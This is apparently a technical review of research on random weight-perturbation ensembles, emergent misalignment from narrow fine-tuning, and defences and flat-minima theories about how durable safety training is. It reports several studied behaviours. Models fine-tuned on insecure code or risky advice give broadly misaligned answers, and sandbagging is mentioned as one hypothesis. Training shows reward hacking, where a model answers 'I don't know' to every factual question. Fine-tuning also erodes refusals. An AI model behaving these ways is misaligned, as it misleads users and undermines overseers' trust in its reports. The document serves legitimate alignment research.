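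Researchers made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each Qwen2.5 model from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested the results on Countdown, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Nearly every change made the smallest models worse, so these models seemed to be at local maxima of accuracy. Many changes improved the large models. In a separate count of 500 changes per model, the share that matched or beat the original model's score rose from 0% at 0.5B to 64% at 32B on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

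The smallest model is probably not at a true local maximum, because GRPO raised its GSM8K accuracy from 39.9% to 48.4% by taking small uphill steps. Random changes to the weights miss the few directions that help, as random slices do.

The 64% is also less impressive than it looks, because a perturbed model with unchanged ability would still match or beat the original about half the time by chance, and ties count in its favour. Much of the rise from 0% may therefore only reflect large models' tolerance of this much noise, which the measurements of basins under random noise also found. The density at larger margins is better evidence, and it also rose with model size at every margin tested.

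Pretraining minimises an average loss over many kinds of text, so the weights can be near a minimum of that average without being near the best point for any one task. Gan and Isola illustrated this with a small network trained to continue simple curves. After they pretrained it on six kinds of curve, some of 1,000 random changes to its weights made it better at continuing a straight line. Without pretraining, none of the changes brought it close to continuing the line well, and after pretraining on straight lines alone, there was almost nothing left to improve.

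### Whether the better models are specialists

To find out whether the same changes help on every task, Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbed models on seven tasks in maths, coding, story ordering and chemistry. They then calculated the "spectral discordance":

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two tasks)

D is 0 if the same models are best at every task, and 1 if a model's rank on one task is unrelated to its rank on the others. D rose with model size. They concluded that the perturbed models are specialists that improve on one task and get worse on others.

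D cannot establish that conclusion. Only a value above 1 (the maximum for seven tasks is about 1.17) would mean that gains on one task tend to come with losses on another. Measurement error also pushes correlations towards zero. If the perturbed copies of a large model hardly differ in real ability, their rankings are mostly due to chance, and D will be close to 1 even if there are no specialists. Gan and Isola also grouped the models into clusters with different strengths, but the algorithm they used, k-means, divides any data into clusters.

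### Guess, select and vote

Their training method, RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each, with σ equal to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training problems.
3. Keep the K copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new problem to all K copies and return their most common answer.

In the main experiments, N was 5,000 and K was 50. Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO, GRPO and ES at what they calculated to be equal training compute. The table shows some of their results as percentages of problems solved.

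| Method | Answers per problem | Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 10.0 | 79.8 | 64.8 | 60.6 |
| Original model with voting | 50 | 12.8 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 61.5 |
| PPO | 1 | 35.3 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 63.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 32.6 | 83.2 | 68.5 | 63.5 |
| ES | 1 | 55.6 | 85.8 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| RandOpt | 50 | 58.4 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 73.7 |
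| ES with voting | 50 | 61.9 | 87.9 | 75.6 | 62.0 |

RandOpt matched or beat PPO and GRPO in most comparisons, but only training compute was held equal. At test time, RandOpt needs 50 answers per problem, while PPO and GRPO gave one. Even training compute was only roughly equal. By Gan and Isola's formulas and listed settings, RandOpt and ES each used the equivalent of about 1 million forward passes, and PPO used about 540,000. GRPO used about 820,000 if its batch size of 1,024 counts answers, or 6.6 million if it counts prompts.

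Voting helped the other methods too. ES with voting beat RandOpt in 26 of the 42 model-task combinations and tied in one. When Gan and Isola added voting to PPO, GRPO and ES on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B, all three reached about 79%, and the differences between methods shrank as training continued.

Some of the baselines hardly learned. On Countdown with Llama-3.1-8B, PPO scored 9.9% and GRPO 10.0%, slightly below the original model's 10.8%. Qiu and colleagues had reached about 50% with reinforcement learning on the same model and game, so RandOpt's 63.6% is weak evidence of how it compares with a successful reinforcement learning run.

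### Reasoning and answer format

Gan and Isola checked how much of the improvement came from correcting the format of answers that were already right. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, RandOpt with N = 3,000 solved 86.7% of the problems under a strict checker. These included problems on which the original model had the right number in the wrong format (19.0% of the test) and problems it had answered incorrectly (12.3%), so format corrections account for about three-fifths of the newly correct answers. Only 0.7% of the problems went from right to wrong. GRPO's gains also came partly from format corrections.

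These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, but its score on the same test is 79.8% in the main results. The two analyses apparently used different scoring, so the split can't be applied to the 7-point gain in the table. The 12.3% also includes mistakes that voting corrected, and it doesn't show that any single copy reasons better.

Another possible explanation is that a model had learned to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and the noise disrupted this behavior. Gan and Isola think this unlikely because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public.

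### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the improvements with the released code and investigated which parts of the method are needed for them in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They call the general procedure "perturb, select and vote", and they kept the selection and the vote while changing what they perturbed.

Perturbing the whole network was unnecessary. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B scored 66.6% unperturbed and 90.8% with all its weights perturbed. Perturbing any single block of layers gave much of this gain. Within the first block, perturbing any one component gave at least 85% of the gain.

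Dufour and colleagues then perturbed the logits, the scores that set each token's probability, instead of the weights. They drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary, multiplied it by a constant σ and added it to that token's logit. Each member of the ensemble had its own list of numbers, which stayed the same at every step and for every problem. Such a bias mainly reorders tokens whose logits are close. With σ = 2, the value used for OLMo-3-7B, it reverses the order of two tokens 36% of the time if their logits differ by 1, but only about 0.02% of the time if they differ by 10.

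These are their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500:

| Method | Candidates tried (N) | Answers per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 1 | 63.3% |
| Random weight changes | 1,000 | 50 | 74.7% |
| Random weight changes | 5,000 | 50 | 80.7% |
| Random output bias | 1,000 | 50 | 81.3% |
| Plain sampling with voting | – | 50 | 77.7% |
| Average of the selected weights | 1,000 | 1 | 62.0% |

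At equal N and K, the output bias scored 6.6 points higher than changing the weights. Giving the weight changes five times as many candidates reduced the gap to 0.6 points, or two of the 300 test problems. The fairest comparison used Gan and Isola's prompts and scoring, with N = 5,000 for both methods. Of its 28 combinations of model and task, 22 showed no statistically detectable difference, the output bias did better in three, and the weight changes did better in three.

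Plain sampling draws 50 answers from the unchanged model at a temperature of 0.7 and takes a vote, with no selection. Of the same 28 comparisons, 16 involved maths, and plain sampling beat weight changes in 11 of those. It also did far better than in the original study. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B, Gan and Isola reported 66.8% for voting with the unchanged model, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.0%, about the same as with weight changes. Much of RandOpt's apparent advantage over simple voting therefore came from a weak baseline.

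Selection still matters when most of a model's samples are bad. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, plain sampling reached 24.9%, weight changes reached 33.2% and the output bias reached 40.4%. A fixed bias or weight change can be tested on 200 problems and reused if it does well, whereas ordinary sampling uses new randomness each time.

Selection can find trivial solutions, though. On a task of sorting chemical reactions into ten classes, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 6.3% to 31.9% with either method, which is the same score as always naming the most common class.

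Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity by arguing that a small change to the weights mostly acts by shifting the logits. They used a linear approximation to predict these shifts for OLMo-3-7B. When the noise changed the top token, the approximation correctly predicted the new one in 89.7% of cases at σ = 0.001, but in only 47.2% at σ = 0.004. The test used fixed text, so it doesn't cover how a changed token alters the text the model writes after it. They tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, while the highest solution densities were in models of up to 32 billion. They say that useful structure may still exist near the pretrained weights.

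Gan and Isola do not appear to have published a reply. Isola gave Dufour and colleagues feedback on their paper, and a revised version of *Neural Thickets* corrects some stated noise sizes and discloses a bug that gave weight matrices of the same shape identical noise. Fixing the bug made little difference in a check on Countdown, where accuracy went from 54.0% to 55.6%. The revision doesn't discuss output biases. But *Neural Thickets* counts any model that does well on the benchmark as an "expert", and it already allowed that nearby experts might differ only in format or style. Everything Dufour and colleagues found is compatible with that weaker claim.

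### Whether better single models lie nearby

A vote among models can be much more accurate than any one of them. Suppose each of 50 models independently gets a problem right with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each with probability 0.1. The right answer then wins the vote more than 99% of the time, although no model is better than the rest. To find out whether better models lie near the pretrained weights, we have to test models individually by setting K to 1.

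Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, give the broadest results, averaged over five models and five tasks. The original models scored 41.9%, the best single copy out of 5,000 scored 43.5%, and a vote among the top 50 scored 56.3%. The best single copy therefore achieved only about a ninth of the vote's gain. Its results also varied widely by model and task. On Countdown, the best copy of OLMo-3-7B improved from 64.8% to 74.4%, but on OlympiadBench the best copy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.2% to 11.9%.

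The copy with the best score often does worse on new problems because its score was partly luck, as in Liang and colleagues' tests. In an experiment by Dufour and colleagues, the top copy of OLMo-3-7B gained 11 points on the problems used to select it but only 2.4 points on new ones. If 2,000 copies all had a true accuracy of 67% and made independent mistakes, the luckiest would score about 11 points above its true accuracy on 200 problems. Real copies share many of their mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

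Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, using a more efficient search that predicts where to look next from earlier scores. In one GSM8K run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on new problems rose with the selection score until the selection score reached about 80%. Among the best candidates, the selection score rose further to 88%, while accuracy on new problems stayed near 68%. Selecting on 1,000 problems instead of 200 raised the best of nine runs from 71.0% to 73.5%, so some better copies existed that the smaller test had failed to identify.

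Much better single models exist but seem to be rare. In one of ten searches, Cendra and colleagues found a version of Qwen2.5-3B that solved 34.5% of Countdown problems, compared with 15.5% for the original. They never found that region of weight space again, even when they searched the same 64-dimensional slice.

Methods that take many steps find better single models more reliably than random sampling does. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) improves random sampling by adjusting the size of the noise for each part of the network. Of 3,000 perturbed copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best scored 16.2% on Countdown and 64.4% on GSM8K. ES scored 35.7% and 73.1% with the same number of perturbed copies. A vote of 25 copies scored higher than ES, and the authors conclude that their method makes better ensembles but not better single models.

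In the averages above, PPO reached 47.7% and GRPO 48.8%, both well ahead of the best random copy, even with the failed Llama runs included. This counts against the idea that gradient-based training gets stuck in poor solutions that random sampling would avoid. Still better solutions may exist, since one round of guessing is a weak search.

In Dufour and colleagues' table, averaging the weights of the 50 selected copies gave an accuracy of 62.0%, slightly below the original model's. This adds little to the evidence against good single models nearby, because the average has hardly left the pretrained weights and is a poor test of what lies further out. Random changes in billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the average of 50 changes is only about a seventh as long as each of them. With σ = 0.001, that is about one and a half times the length of a single ES update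 at the settings of Qiu and colleagues, who made 500 updates.

Zhang and colleagues set the step length separately. A reward-weighted average then gained about 1.2 points on GSM8K with both Qwen2.5-3B and OLMo-3-7B, but nothing on story ordering. Their full method, CoRP, gives more weight to changes that agree with the average direction, accepts an update only if it also helps on held-out problems, and can repeat the process from the new weights. Starting from 500 random changes, it produced single models that averaged 50.0% and beat the best random copy in 24 of 25 cases. The random changes therefore contain information about where better single models lie, but choosing only the highest scorer discards most of that information.

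Gan and Isola also turned their ensemble into one model. They collected the answers of the 50 selected copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B to 500 GSM8K training problems, kept the harder problems, and trained the original model on those answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% the ensemble reached by voting. They did not try the same training on answers sampled from the unchanged model, which would show whether the random weight changes had contributed anything.

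## Whether runs with equal loss can differ in alignment

Let L(θ) be the fine-tuning loss and A(θ) a score for how well aligned the model's answers are on questions outside the fine-tuning data. A wider search can improve alignment without worsening task performance only if A varies widely among weights with about the same L and the search ends at high A more often than gradient descent does. The BERT runs that scored alike on MNLI but very differently on HANS show that such variation is possible, though they are weak evidence about harmful behaviour in current models.

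A fair test has to compare runs with roughly equal loss L, because when the fine-tuning data are harmful, a run that has learned less will usually look better aligned. A model with no fine-tuning would look best.

### Emergent misalignment

The most relevant experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful answers in one narrow domain makes a model misbehave far outside it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment on its flaws. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning.

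When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, training on the same answers did not produce similar misalignment, so the insecure code alone did not cause it.

A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well could fit the original data, and so could a model that behaves badly in general. The loss may not distinguish between them because the data contain only coding requests. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable. If so, gradient descent may find the generally misaligned model instead of the better-aligned one because it is easier to reach.

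Betley and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with five seeds, testing it every 10 steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code differed in their coding before step 40, but their answers to the alignment tests diverged only after about step 40. Performance on the coding task kept improving after that point, so stopping there to avoid misalignment would sacrifice some of that performance, and Betley and colleagues concluded that early stopping is not a simple remedy. Checkpoints from different steps also have different losses, so comparing them does not show whether models with equal loss can differ in alignment.

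### Changing the learning-rate schedule

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, ran the most direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice for about 300 steps, using different learning-rate schedules. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly, one with restarts raises it again at intervals, and a cyclic one moves it up and down repeatedly. Large steps late in training might move the weights from one minimum to another. The cosine runs used warm-ups of 5, 30 or 80 steps, and the cyclic runs used three patterns.

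The test questions were Betley and colleagues' eight questions in three formats each, 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark, and up to 200 everyday user questions. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 or 100 answers to each. Language models then scored the answers from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for harmlessness.

Their main measure was the largest alignment advantage of any run that also had a lower training loss:

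D = max { A(i) − A(j) } over all pairs of runs with L(i) < L(j)

For example, if run i has a loss of 1.20 and a score of 45, and run j has a loss of 1.25 and a score of 40, the pair gives a difference of 5. If run i had the higher loss, the pair would not count, since run i might be better aligned only because it had learned less.

In the table, each cell gives the result for alignment and then for harmlessness. The correlations are between training loss and score.

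| Questions | Number | Largest difference | Correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 24 | 16.1 / 17.0 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 38 / 48 |
| Harmfulness | 24 | 14.4 / 15.7 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 19 / 22 |
| Harmfulness | 100 | 4.1 / 4.9 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 18 / 22 |
| Harmfulness | 320 | 1.5 / 2.1 | 0.84 / 0.75 | 18 / 22 |
| Everyday | 24 | 9.9 / 18.8 | 0.42 / 0.30 | 34 / 69 |
| Everyday | 200 | 4.1 / 4.1 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 34 / 68 |

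The positive correlations mean that runs with lower loss tended to have lower alignment scores. Models that were better at giving risky financial advice tended to behave worse elsewhere. With 24 questions, some runs seemed to depart from this pattern by 10 to 19 points, but on all 320 harmfulness questions the largest departure was about 2 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the schedules had not produced a meaningfully better-aligned model at equal or lower loss.

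### Why a small test exaggerates the differences

D is a maximum over many pairs, so it depends on the runs with the luckiest and unluckiest scores. The reported significance levels imply that each correlation on the harmfulness questions uses 32 to 34 data points. Suppose 33 runs are equally well aligned overall, but each does better or worse on particular questions, with a standard deviation of 20 points per question. With 24 questions, the standard error of a run's average is 4.1 points, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest of the 33 averages is about 17 points. With 320 questions, the expected gap shrinks to 4.7 points.

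Half the time, the highest-scoring run will also have a lower loss than the lowest-scoring one. Otherwise, there will usually be another pair in which the run with lower loss scores higher by nearly as much. Chance alone could therefore produce differences as large as those on the 24-question tests. Sampling more answers to each question would not reduce this variation, because it comes from which questions are in the test.

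In the experiment, D fell faster than in this example, from 15.7 points on 24 harmfulness questions to 2.1 on 320. The effect of training loss can explain this, because once the noise is small, only runs with nearly equal loss can go against the general trend. If one run had really been 10 points better aligned than another with higher loss, D would have levelled off at around 10 as the test grew.

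D can also miss a better solution. If one run were 20 points better aligned than the rest but had the highest loss by 0.01, D would count none of its advantages. Comparing each run's score with the score expected at its loss would avoid this. The correlations give a rough idea of how much alignment could differ at equal loss. On the 320 harmfulness questions, a straight-line relation with loss accounts for 56% to 71% of the variation in scores between runs. On the 200 everyday questions, it accounts for only about a quarter, so differences at equal loss may be larger there, although some of the remaining variation is noise.

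### What the schedules could have missed

The experiment covered one model, one harmful dataset and one set of starting weights. LoRA runs of about 300 steps may stay in the basin where they start, whatever the schedule. The cyclic runs with the same learning rate had nearly identical loss curves, and the cosine runs' curves converged by the end. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the loss between the trained models, and they acknowledge that the runs may share a minimum or have reached different minima that are equally misaligned.

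With only 33 runs, the test could also miss a rare basin. If 12% of runs ended in a better-aligned basin, the same share as BERT runs in the smaller cluster, 33 independent runs would include at least one 98.5% of the time. If only 2% did, the test would miss them all about half the time. Runs that differ only in their schedule are probably less varied than independent ones, so the real chance of missing a rare basin is higher.

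Small differences in measured alignment can also come from the scoring method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the misalignment rate for identical answers. If answers count as misaligned below a score of 30, a model whose answers all score 29 has a misalignment rate of 100%, and one whose answers all score 31 has a rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues avoided the threshold problem by averaging the scores.

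An apparent difference in alignment between two minima could also come from surface features of the training data, such as answer length or format. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length accounted for most of an effect in which a few aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers removed those differences, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

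### Changing the objective or the data

Another approach keeps gradient descent but changes what it optimises. Kaczér and colleagues tested several such defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 32B version, training the models on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice.

One defence adds a KL penalty to the supervised loss:

total loss = supervised loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

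They set λ to 0.1. Another defence mixes in ordinary, harmless examples, amounting to 5% of the fine-tuning data. These can be chosen at random or by a selection method. To select examples, Kaczér and colleagues deliberately trained misaligned models on other harmful datasets, then looked for answers to which those models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. They left out refusals because these had made the trained models less coherent.

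A third defence uses a "persona vector", a direction in the model's internal activity associated with malicious behaviour. Developers add this vector during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to move in that direction, and remove it afterwards.

The table gives percentages of answers from the 7B model, averaged over the four harmful datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain | Incoherent, general questions |
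|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Random harmless data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

With selected harmless data, the models gave bad answers in the trained domain as often as undefended models did, yet misalignment elsewhere fell from 18.8% to 1.0%. This is good evidence that some weights produce the narrow behaviour but are much better aligned in general. Gradient descent reached them without a wider search once the training data favoured them. However, the match was measured by behaviour on 30 held-out questions per domain, and Kaczér and colleagues do not compare the models' losses on the harmful data. Most scores also come from single runs.

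The KL penalty and persona vector reduced general misalignment about as much, but also reduced what the models learned in the trained domain. A developer would not mind a model failing to learn harmful behaviour, but the same defences could block useful learning, so Kaczér and colleagues also trained models on harmless tasks.

One task was to simplify algebraic expressions in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. At the three levels with swapped symbols, the model solved 30% to 38% of problems after ordinary fine-tuning but at most 1% after training with the KL penalty, which was no better than before training. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on question answering in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy there was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

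The penalty compares the models on the training examples themselves, so it discourages the changes that an unusual task requires. But λ = 0.1 seems too small to explain a complete failure. If the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million, leaving the model unchanged results in a supervised loss of 13.8. Learning the token almost perfectly results in a KL divergence of 13.8, which adds only 1.38 to the loss after multiplying by 0.1. If the code averages both terms over the same tokens, the total loss is much lower after learning. Either the code gives the penalty more weight than the formula does, or training got stuck far from the best weights.

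The persona vector did little harm in supervised training on harmless tasks but much more in reinforcement learning. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With the persona vector, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. Accuracy was 88% with a KL penalty and 91% with 5% random harmless data mixed in.

### Gradient-free search for alignment goals

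Several groups have used gradient-free search to train models for helpfulness, safety or honesty. They compared it with gradient methods, but not at equal loss or reward, so their results cannot show whether gradient-free search finds better-aligned models when loss or reward is the same.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *EvoPref* that gradient descent often ends in poor local minima and misses better-aligned models. Their method evolves 32 LoRA adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scoring each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It also keeps an archive of adapters with different combinations of scores. With equal computing time, it reached a median of 75.5% on a preference test, compared with 75.0% for the gradient-based method ORPO. The difference was larger for coverage of different kinds of preference, where it reached 82.5% and ORPO reached 70.0%.

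These results do not show that ORPO was stuck in a local minimum, because the two methods differ in their objectives as well as their search. Guo and colleagues also define coverage for a set of models, which favours an archive of typically 100 to 300 adapters over a single trained model.

Guo and colleagues' theory does not fill the gap. It assumes that one gradient run covers only one of about 50 kinds of preference, or 2%, although ORPO covered 70% in the experiment. For the archive, they report a predicted coverage of about 80%, close to what they observed. But with the settings they list, their formula gives 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. It gives 80% only if one leaves out a division by 4 in the exponent.

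*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) begins with ordinary supervised training of LoRA adapters. It then splits each LoRA factor into singular values and their directions, freezes the directions, and searches over the singular values alone. For a 7B model, this leaves about 1,800 numbers to adjust. The search uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adjusts the distribution of its random changes based on which ones scored well.

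Researchers trained Mistral-7B with ESSA and with GRPO using LoRA, on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with a separate model supplying the reward. ESSA reached a higher reward, but when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred ESSA's in 12% of cases, GRPO's in 12%, and neither in 76%. The extra reward brought no visible improvement in behaviour. It may have come from quirks of the reward model, or GPT-4o may have been unable to detect a small improvement.

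On instruction-following, ESSA scored 55.5% and GRPO with LoRA scored 48.3%, but ESSA sampled about 14 times as many answers. PPO and online DPO, two other gradient-based methods, each scored 55.9% with LoRA. GRPO scored 69.2% when it trained all the weights.

ESSA's advantage was clearest when Korotyshova and colleagues restricted GRPO to the same singular values. GRPO reached at most 51.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 72.3% for ESSA, and even random search reached 63.6%. That small space therefore contained better solutions than GRPO found. However, the scores alone do not show that GRPO was at a local optimum, and the benchmark tests mathematics, not alignment.

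In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a form of gradient-free search that estimates gradients by comparing the losses of randomly perturbed models. They report that it was ineffective when used for the whole of safety training because it converged more slowly and less stably than ordinary gradient descent.

### Training a model to know what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used evolution strategies for a goal related to honesty. They asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The reward was one point for a correct answer, plus another if the model's report matched whether it had answered correctly.

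Simply counting matching reports can be misleading. A model that answers 35% of questions correctly can match 65% of the time by always reporting that it doesn't know. Park and colleagues therefore used the measure

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" reports when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" reports when wrong)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A model that always gives the same report cannot do well on it. Reporting "yes" for 70% of the questions it gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong gives a d′ of 0.91.

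The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. The average reward is the sum of the accuracy and the share of matching reports.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Matching reports | Average reward | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 42.9% | 53.3% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 42.8% | 64.8% | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 1.5B | ES | 41.9% | 68.9% | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| 3B | None | 35.7% | 62.7% | 0.98 | 0.29 |
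| 3B | GRPO | 35.0% | 70.5% | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| 3B | ES | 51.2% | 69.6% | 1.21 | 1.02 |

ES gave the highest d′ in both models, but it also gave the highest average reward, so the higher d′ may simply reflect further optimisation of the reward. Comparing GRPO with an earlier ES checkpoint that had the same reward could test this. In the 3B model, GRPO's reports matched slightly more often, and ES's higher reward came from its accuracy.

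Park and colleagues argue that gradient-based training is poorly suited to this task because backpropagation cannot connect the two separate conversations. Reinforcement learning does not need that connection because it can reward the answers in both conversations using the joint score. The GRPO results suggest that gradient-based training can learn much of the skill.

When Park and colleagues rewarded only matching reports, the model trained with ES learned to answer "I don't know" to every factual question and then report that it didn't know. Accuracy fell almost to zero. ES therefore does not prevent reward hacking in general, although it avoided the meaningless answers that GRPO learned in the conciseness task. A lower learning rate reduced the problem, but the 1.5B model's accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%. With the joint reward, ES kept accuracy at 41.9% and produced a higher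 d′ (0.93 rather than 0.65).

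## Whether flatter solutions keep their alignment

Developers and users often fine-tune a model again after its safety training, and two models that refuse harmful requests equally often before this fine-tuning may behave differently after it. A wider search of the weights could therefore be worthwhile even without a better score, if it found solutions whose alignment lasts longer. Researchers usually look for such solutions in flat regions, because if the loss on safety examples rises slowly in every direction, a later update of a given size should do less damage.

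### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one uphill step. It computes the gradient g, moves a distance ρ along it, computes a second gradient there, and applies that second gradient at the original weights:

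ε = ρg/‖g‖

θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ + ε)

Suppose the loss is L(x) = 2x², which has curvature 4, and training starts at x = 1 with ρ and η both 0.1. The slope is positive there, so SAM uses the slope at x = 1.1, which is 4.4, and moves from 1 to 0.56. Ordinary gradient descent uses the slope at x = 1, which is 4, and moves to 0.60. With a tenth of the curvature, SAM moves to 0.956 and gradient descent to 0.960, so the extra distance SAM moves falls from 0.04 to 0.004.

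Both methods move towards x = 0, the only minimum of this loss. SAM does not settle there because it always uses the slope a little further out, so it overshoots and ends up alternating between about 0.025 and −0.025. In the shallower bowl, it gets only 0.002 away from the minimum on each side. The highest loss within 0.1 of the minimum is 0.02 in the steep bowl and 0.002 in the shallow one, so SAM's objective favours the shallow bowl if both have the same lowest loss.

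With more weights, SAM can move to flatter points without leaving a valley. In the earlier example (ab − 1)², every point on the curve ab = 1 is a global minimum, but the curvature across the valley is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). SAM tends to drift along the valley floor towards (1, 1).

### How curvature can bend training towards unsafe weights

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. This is surprising if refusal depends on only a few directions in weight space, because a random update in billions of dimensions has almost no component along those directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that an update can start out orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety and then curve into them.

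They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. For a small move Δθ away from an aligned model, the loss of alignment is about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. Suppose that the model then trains on a new task whose loss has gradient g and Hessian H at the start. In the limit of very small steps, its weights after a time t have moved by approximately

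−tg + (t²/2)Hg

The first term gives a straight line, and the second adds the curvature. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Suppose the new task's loss is −x − xy and the alignment loss is 4y², and training starts at x = y = 0. The first step changes only x, which doesn't affect the alignment loss. But as x grows, the task loss begins to slope in the y direction too, so y also grows. After a short training time t, y is about t²/2 and the alignment loss is about t⁴. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the alignment loss sixteenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0016.

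Springer and colleagues state this fourth-power law for language models under three conditions. F must have a few large eigenvalues, with the rest near zero. The new task's gradient must have almost no component along the corresponding eigenvectors, but the bend Hg must have a substantial one. They also assume that the original model is already optimal for the alignment skill and that training follows plain gradient descent for a short time, though they relax the first assumption in an appendix.

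The proof has a gap. It subtracts an error that can be as large as a multiple of t³ from a term that grows as t⁴. When t is small, the error can exceed that term, making the lower bound negative and therefore useless as a guarantee. The law does hold in the two-weight example, and a corrected proof may be possible if the first gradient has no effect at all on the safety answers. Even a small component along the sensitive directions makes the alignment loss grow as t² at first.

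Springer and colleagues also call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but that applies only to tasks whose training loss bends the fine-tuning path in the required way. They did not measure the bend, which they say would take too much computation.

### What the experiments on this theory test

The first experiment supports the condition on F. Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers, projected them onto 4,096 random directions, and found that the eigenvalues of F fell off steeply. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also reports that refusal depends on a concentrated Fisher structure, and that fine-tuning on as few as 100 random harmless examples can displace this structure with much less damage to the model's usefulness. *LoX* (2025) found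 that models that kept more of the low-rank part of their safety update lost less safety after training on maths problems.

In the second experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. A language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows some of the average scores.

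| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

They state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama did not become more harmful when LoRA trained it on summaries or maths.

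For each trained model, they also calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, from its weight change, ΔW. With full fine-tuning, the score was low for the harmless datasets and high for most of the others, including the kind of bad advice that causes emergent misalignment. But the score did not track harmfulness closely. The maths dataset, which counted as harmless and had low overlap, made Qwen almost as harmful as risky financial advice did. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

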